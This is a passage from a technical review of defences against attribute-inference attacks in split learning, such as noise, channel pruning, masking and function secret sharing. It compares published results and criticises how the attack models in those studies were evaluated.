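However, even when smashed data has a low correlation with the whole photograph, its thousands of numbers can still encode a yes-or-no attribute such as the person's sex. Vepakomma and colleagues also tried replacing x in the penalty with the sensitive attribute, such as race, but they judged the result by looking at reconstructed faces and did not report how often an attack model could still infer the person's race.

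The penalty doesn't stop a hijacking server either. Pasquini and colleagues found that the hijacker's training objective overrides it, and that the server can choose target activations that already have a low distance correlation with the input.

### Adding noise

A client can also add random noise to the smashed data before sending it. In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020) raised the noise until an attacker could no longer reconstruct faces. At that point, the noise had a standard deviation of 400 and the server's predictions were close to random guessing.

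Differential privacy doesn't give the client an easy way to choose how much noise to add. Deng, Lu and Duan (2026) point out in *InfoDecom* that ordinary differential privacy would require any two people's smashed data to be indistinguishable, so the server couldn't give them different predictions. Researchers have therefore designed weaker guarantees, which set the noise according to how much information about the input the client's layers pass on. The clients with the least computing power, such as phones and cameras, usually run only a few layers. These layers pass on a lot of information, so the guarantees require heavy noise.

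Zheng and Li let the network learn where to put the noise. For each record, the client's layers produce a mean and a spread for every number, and the client sends a random draw from the resulting bell curves. Training minimises

ℓ(ŷ, y) + λ · I(a; t) + κ · I(ŷ; t),

where I is mutual information, t is the sensitive attribute, and λ and κ are adjustable weights. The second term protects the smashed data, and the third makes the predictions themselves less dependent on the attribute. During split training, the client can calculate the gradients of both penalties itself and add them to the gradient that the server returns.

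Zheng and Li also prove a limit on any attacker who has only the smashed data. For an attribute with two equally common values and I(a; t) measured in bits,

Pr[correct guess] ≤ ½ · (1 + √(1 − (1 − I(a; t))²)).

If the smashed data contain 0.1 bits about the attribute, no attacker can be right more than 72% of the time. At 0.01 bits the limit is 57%, and at zero it is 50%. But these limits depend on the true mutual information, which training only approximates from small batches. They therefore explain why the method should work but don't guarantee that a particular network is protected.

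The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the better of two attacks. The base rates are estimates, mostly from Song and Shmatikov's versions of the same data.

| Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Base rate | No defence | Adversarial training | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: age | Sex | about 52 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 61.4 |
| UTKFace: age | Race | about 43 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.2 |
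| Medical records: mortality index | Sex | about 55 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 55.1 |
| Medical records: mortality index | Age band | about 16 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 21.0 |
| Tweets: author's age | Author | about 7 | 47.1 | 36.6 | 26.6 |

Learned noise reduced task accuracy by at most two percentage points in these five cases. On the face data, it removed most of the leak, but the attacker still scored about 6 to 9 points above the base rate.

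### Training against a proxy adversary

The adversarial training in that table subtracts λ times the proxy adversary's loss from the task loss, a method that Song and Shmatikov found inadequate in 2019. If λ is 0.5, the task loss is 0.40 and the proxy's loss is 0.50, the total is 0.15. A change that raises the task loss to 0.42 and the proxy's loss to 0.65 lowers the total to 0.095, so training would make it.

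Maximising the proxy's error can leave the attribute exposed. For an attribute with two equally common values, a proxy that has learned nothing and always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The client can raise the loss further by making the proxy confidently wrong, but an attacker who notices this can reverse the predictions. Deng and colleagues describe a 2019 variant that avoids this problem by maximising the proxy's uncertainty instead.

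Someone also has to train the proxy adversary on records labelled with the sensitive attribute. Alhindi and colleagues give the proxy the same design as the server's part of the network, so a client that trained it without help would have to do much of the computation that split learning is meant to shift to the server.

### Removing channels

In an image network, each layer's output consists of channels, grids of numbers that each respond to a different kind of feature. Singh and colleagues' defence, DISCO, removes the channels that reveal the attribute. A small extra network on the client scores the channels for each photograph, and the client sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero before it sends the rest. This filter network learns to minimise

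ρ · (task loss) − (proxy adversary's loss),

where ρ sets the balance. The client's other layers train only for the task. The separation lets a client keep different filters for, say, race and glasses, and change the share of channels it removes without retraining its own layers, provided the server's layers have trained with several settings.

Singh and colleagues tested DISCO against an attack model trained on pairs from a colluding client. The attack model's accuracy at inferring race in FairFace fell from 31.9% to 19.0%, and its accuracy at inferring sex in CelebA fell from 72.9% to 61.2%. Task accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases.

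In 2026, Alhindi and colleagues combined adversarial training with a simpler way of choosing channels. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each channel and then multiply it by a trained scaling factor, γ. If γ is near zero, the channel contributes little to the layers that follow. Their method, CPAT, trains the client's layers to minimise

task loss − λ₁ · (proxy adversary's loss) + λ₂ · Σ|γ|.

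The last term pushes the scaling factors towards zero unless a channel earns its place. The training then goes as follows:

1. Train the client's layers, the server's layers and the proxy adversary together for a set number of epochs.
2. Rank the channels by the size of their scaling factors.
3. Remove a fixed share of the lowest-ranked channels from the client's and the server's layers.
4. Continue training, which can bring a removed channel back into use, and repeat.

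The client needs no extra network during inference. DISCO's filter increased prediction time by 28%, while CPAT roughly halved the number of parameters in ResNet18.

The ranking doesn't use the sensitive attribute directly, so it isn't obvious why pruning should protect the attribute. One plausible reason is that adversarial training leaves traces of the attribute in weak channels, which the proxy misses but a new attack model can amplify. Pruning those channels would remove the traces. Alhindi and colleagues didn't test pruning without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much each contributes to the protection.

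### Masking parts of a picture

Higgins and colleagues wanted a defence that a client could add to a finished network without retraining it. They start with class activation maps, which are heat maps of the parts of a picture that influence a model's decision. The client blurs or blacks out the areas that matter to a model predicting the sensitive attribute but not to the task model. Areas that both models use stay visible.

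Pictures are masked only while the defence is being prepared. The client runs the original and masked pictures through its layers and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, to turn the smashed data of the originals into that of the masked pictures. Afterwards, the autoencoder alters the smashed data of every new picture.

In the lipstick and hat experiment on VGG16, with the cut after the fourth convolutional layer, blacking out lowered the attack's accuracy on hats from 94% to 83% and left accuracy on the lipstick task at 89%. Blurring lowered the attack's accuracy only from 90% to 89%. The best result came from ResNet50 with a later cut, where the attack's accuracy fell from 73% to 50% while the task's stayed at about 85%. But 73% was a low starting point, since a parallel run on the undefended network reached 88%. The test also used only 200 pictures.

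If the client doesn't know which attribute to protect, it can mask every area that the task doesn't seem to use. Blacking out those areas reduced the performance of both the attack and the task to about 50%. The server apparently needs some of them even when the heat map suggests otherwise.

Principal component analysis is an alternative that needs less computation. It reduces the smashed data to the few directions in which they vary most. At the deepest of three cuts on ResNet50, keeping five components preserved the task's accuracy and reduced the attack to guessing. At the two earlier cuts, the method didn't do both.

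### How the pruning method compared

In Alhindi and colleagues' FairFace experiment, adversarial training alone lowered the attack's accuracy at inferring race by 7 points, and CPAT lowered it from above 90% to about 20%. ResNet18's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 84% to about 81%.

They also tested PAN (a 2019 adversarial-training method), NoPeek, DISCO and the addition of random noise. Their weaker attacker knows the design of the client's layers. The stronger one also knows some of the client's training settings, though the paper names only the learning rate (the size of each training step). Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the weaker attack, then the stronger one. CPAT here protects EfficientNet-B0, a small network meant for devices such as phones.

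| Defence | FairFace: race | CelebA: sex | CIFAR-10: living or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 83 / over 90 | high / high | 99 / 99 |
| NoPeek | 62 / over 90 | lowered / 88 | 40 / 58 |
| DISCO | about 20 / over 90 | high / high | 99 / 99 |
| Random noise | about 20 / over 90 | lowered / 95 | 58 / 99 |
| CPAT | about 20 / about 20 | 61 / 61 | 58 / 88 |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reached 95% against the ResNet18 version of CPAT. Noise was the only defence that badly harmed task performance, which fell from 84% to 69% on FairFace and from 85% to 46% on CIFAR-10.

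The table favours CPAT in one respect. The other defences protect ResNet18 with the cut partway through, whereas the EfficientNet-B0 client runs eight of the network's nine stages and leaves the server only the last. Moving the cut makes a large difference under the stronger attack:

| Data | Earliest cut | Deepest cut |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace: race | 73 | 20 |
| CelebA: sex | 91 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10: living or not | 98 | 88 |

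CPAT protected against the stronger attack only when the client did nearly all the computation. Heavier pruning did not make the earliest cut workable. The attack on race still scored 83% when 50% of the client's channels were removed, and 73% when 70% were removed. With 90% removed, the network performed its own task no better than chance.

Part of the improvement at deeper cuts may come from a smaller attack model rather than from the defence. For ResNet18, the main attack model had the same design as the server's part of the network. If the researchers did the same for EfficientNet-B0, the attack model shrank to a single stage at the deepest cut.

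### Whether the weaker attack was undertrained

An attacker trains their own attack model and can choose any learning rate. The client used 0.0003, which is an ordinary value. An attacker with labelled pairs doesn't need to know the client's rate, because they can set some pairs aside, test several rates and keep the best. On FairFace, using the client's rate raised the success of the attack on DISCO from about 20% to over 90%. The smashed data must already have contained the information that the weaker attack failed to learn.

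The base rates support the same conclusion. CPAT held the weaker attack to 20% on FairFace, 61% on CelebA and 58% on CIFAR-10. Always giving the most common answer would score about 19%, 61% and 60%. The attack would get similar scores if the defence had removed the attribute completely, but also if the attack model had learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image. Against NoPeek on CIFAR-10, the attack scored 40%, the same as answering "not living" every time.

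In CIFAR-10, the type of object determines whether it is living. Under CPAT, the server classifies the object type correctly for about 81% of pictures, so it can infer the attribute correctly at least that often without any attack model. An attack that scores 58% on the same smashed data has therefore missed information about the attribute that the data contains.

The stronger attack also fails the check, because it scored 58% against NoPeek although the server's task accuracy was at least 81%. Singh and colleagues' own test of DISCO fails too. They report an attack accuracy of 22% on a network that named 92% of the objects correctly, but the attribute has two values, so an attacker could have reversed those guesses and been right 78% of the time.

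No such check exists for the face images, where the task reveals little about the attribute. The stronger attack scored 20% on race, which may mean that the defence works or that the attack model again failed to learn. Researchers could test this by training the same attack model to predict the task label from the protected data. If its accuracy on that label is well below the server's, its failure on race isn't evidence that the defence protects privacy.

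The high scores are doubtful as well. Alhindi and colleagues' stronger attack identified race for 98% of people on an undefended network, while Singh and colleagues' attack identified it for 31.9% on the same dataset and type of network. With noise on CIFAR-10, the server named fewer than half of the objects correctly, but the attack correctly identified whether an object was a living thing 99% of the time. Testing an attack model on pictures it had trained on could produce such figures, though the paper describes separate training and test pictures. If the high scores are inflated, the rival defences are better than they appear in the table.

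### Attacks retrained on protected data

A fair test of a countermeasure must train the attack model on the protected smashed data. Suppose a defence only shuffles the channels into a new fixed order. The channels no longer match those an existing attack model was trained on, so its accuracy at inferring race falls to the base rate. But the shuffle removes no information, so a new attack model trained on the shuffled data will do as well as the old one did before the change.

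Adversarial training can do something similar, because its objective only requires the proxy adversary to fail. The client's layers may shift the attribute into a form that the proxy doesn't detect. Singh and colleagues warn that the proxy's accuracy during training can give a false sense of privacy.

Retraining is a realistic ability for an attacker. The server's layers usually learn to work with the protected data, and a colluding client can supply new labelled pairs from the protected layers. Higgins and colleagues keep the server's layers fixed in their scheme, but they still accept that a strong attacker could always retrain on what the client sends.

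Zheng and Li's tests come closest to what a sceptical client should ask for. They trained each attack with eight combinations of learning rate and other settings and reported the most accurate. They also tried Song and Shmatikov's transformation of the activations, which usually helped the attacker against the other defences but made almost no difference against learned noise. Giving the attacker more labelled pairs helps against an undefended network but had no clear effect on the protected one. The remaining weakness is that the attack models were all small networks of one design, so a larger one might recover more information.

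### Why blocking reconstruction isn't enough

Many defences aim to stop the server from recovering the input. Higgins and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on VGG16 with the same mask, a blur. The similarity between a test photograph and its reconstruction fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the attack on hats still scored 89%. (The two tests used autoencoders of different depth, so the comparison isn't exact.)

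An encoding can prevent reconstruction and still reveal a sensitive attribute, because rebuilding an image requires the value of nearly every pixel, while a yes-or-no attribute is only one bit. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, promotes a method of encoding records before they leave their owner. The method reduced each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. Nobody could rebuild the image from those numbers, but a simple classifier used them to identify the digit correctly 98.6% of the time. If the images were medical scans labelled by diagnosis, the encoding would hide the scan but reveal the diagnosis.

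Deng and colleagues treat whatever a person can recognise in a picture as private. Their client discards the coarse patterns that people rely on, keeps the fine detail and adds noise. They chose this design because a network can classify pictures from fine detail alone. An attack model may therefore be able to recognise a person's sex from the same detail, but they did not test this.

Preventing an attacker from reconstructing an image doesn't necessarily prevent them from inferring a sensitive attribute, or vice versa. DeepObfuscator (2021), cited by Alhindi and colleagues, reports this and trains the client against two proxy adversaries at once, one that reconstructs the image and one that infers the attribute.

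### Attributes tied to the task

No defence can hide an attribute that the prediction itself reveals. Since the server computes its prediction ŷ from the smashed data,

I(t; a) ≥ I(t; ŷ).

An attacker can learn at least as much about the sensitive attribute t from the smashed data as from the model's prediction. If t depends on the correct label, reducing this minimum leakage means making the predictions less accurate or more similar across groups.

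Singh and colleagues tested DISCO on smile prediction. It lowered the attack's accuracy on whether a person's mouth was open only from 81.4% to 78.3%, but guessing from the smile alone was right for 77.5% in Malekzadeh and colleagues' version of the same dataset. DISCO therefore removed nearly all the information about the mouth that can't be inferred from the smile. On whether the person had a big nose, which is less related to smiling, the attack's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 55.9%.

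Alhindi and colleagues use "correlated" in a different sense, for attributes that occupy the same part of the picture, such as smiling and wearing lipstick. With ResNet18, CPAT lowered the attack's success on lipstick from 99% to just under 80%. Sharing a region may make two attributes harder for a network to separate, but it doesn't set a minimum as the inequality does, because a client could in principle pass on the shape of a mouth without its colour.

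### Encryption and secret sharing

Encryption hides both the task information and the sensitive attribute from the server, so the client doesn't have to remove information the task needs to protect the attribute. With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts the smashed data, the server computes on the encrypted values, and only the client can decrypt the result. *Split Without a Leak* combines homomorphic encryption with the U-shaped protocol.

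Encryption can greatly increase the size of the data. Samuelson, who works for a company with a rival approach, cites CryptoNets, an early system that turned a 784-byte picture into about 367.5 megabytes of encrypted data. Packing 4,096 pictures together reduced this to about 92 kilobytes per picture, still more than a hundred times the original size.

Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2025), in *Split Happens*, use function secret sharing, which needs two servers but less computation. The client adds a secret random number, the mask, to each value in the smashed data and sends the masked values to both servers. It also gives each server one share of the function they are to calculate, so that

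f = f₀ + f₁.

In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The client wants to double 37 and adds the mask 812, so the servers see 849, which could stand for any number from 0 to 999 depending on the mask. One server returns 530 and the other 544, neither of which is informative alone. The client adds them to get 1,074, which becomes 74.

The servers never see the plain gradients either, and the client runs the last layer and keeps the labels. An attack model trained on masked values can't learn to infer any attribute, so the client doesn't have to guess which attributes need protecting. The protection assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't combine the data they hold. Two companies with a business relationship might not meet these conditions.

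Khan and colleagues trained small networks for ten epochs with and without the protection. The table gives their results for the smaller of two networks.

| Data | Training time (minutes) | Data exchanged in training (MB) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 → 171 | 692 → 1,434 | 99.3 → 97.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 → 362 | 694 → 2,660 | 89.7 → 79.2 |
| CIFAR | 1.2 → 570 | 578 → 2,217 | 65.8 → 45.8 |

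Secret sharing doesn't have to reduce accuracy on CIFAR. AriaNN, an earlier system that uses it to protect the entire network, kept an accuracy of 65.6% but took 2,234 minutes. The extra time is harder to avoid, since even the faster method took more than a hundred times as long as ordinary split learning in every case, on networks far smaller than ResNet18.

Encryption hides the smashed data only from the servers. If the client later shares its decrypted predictions, the recipient can still try to infer attributes from them.
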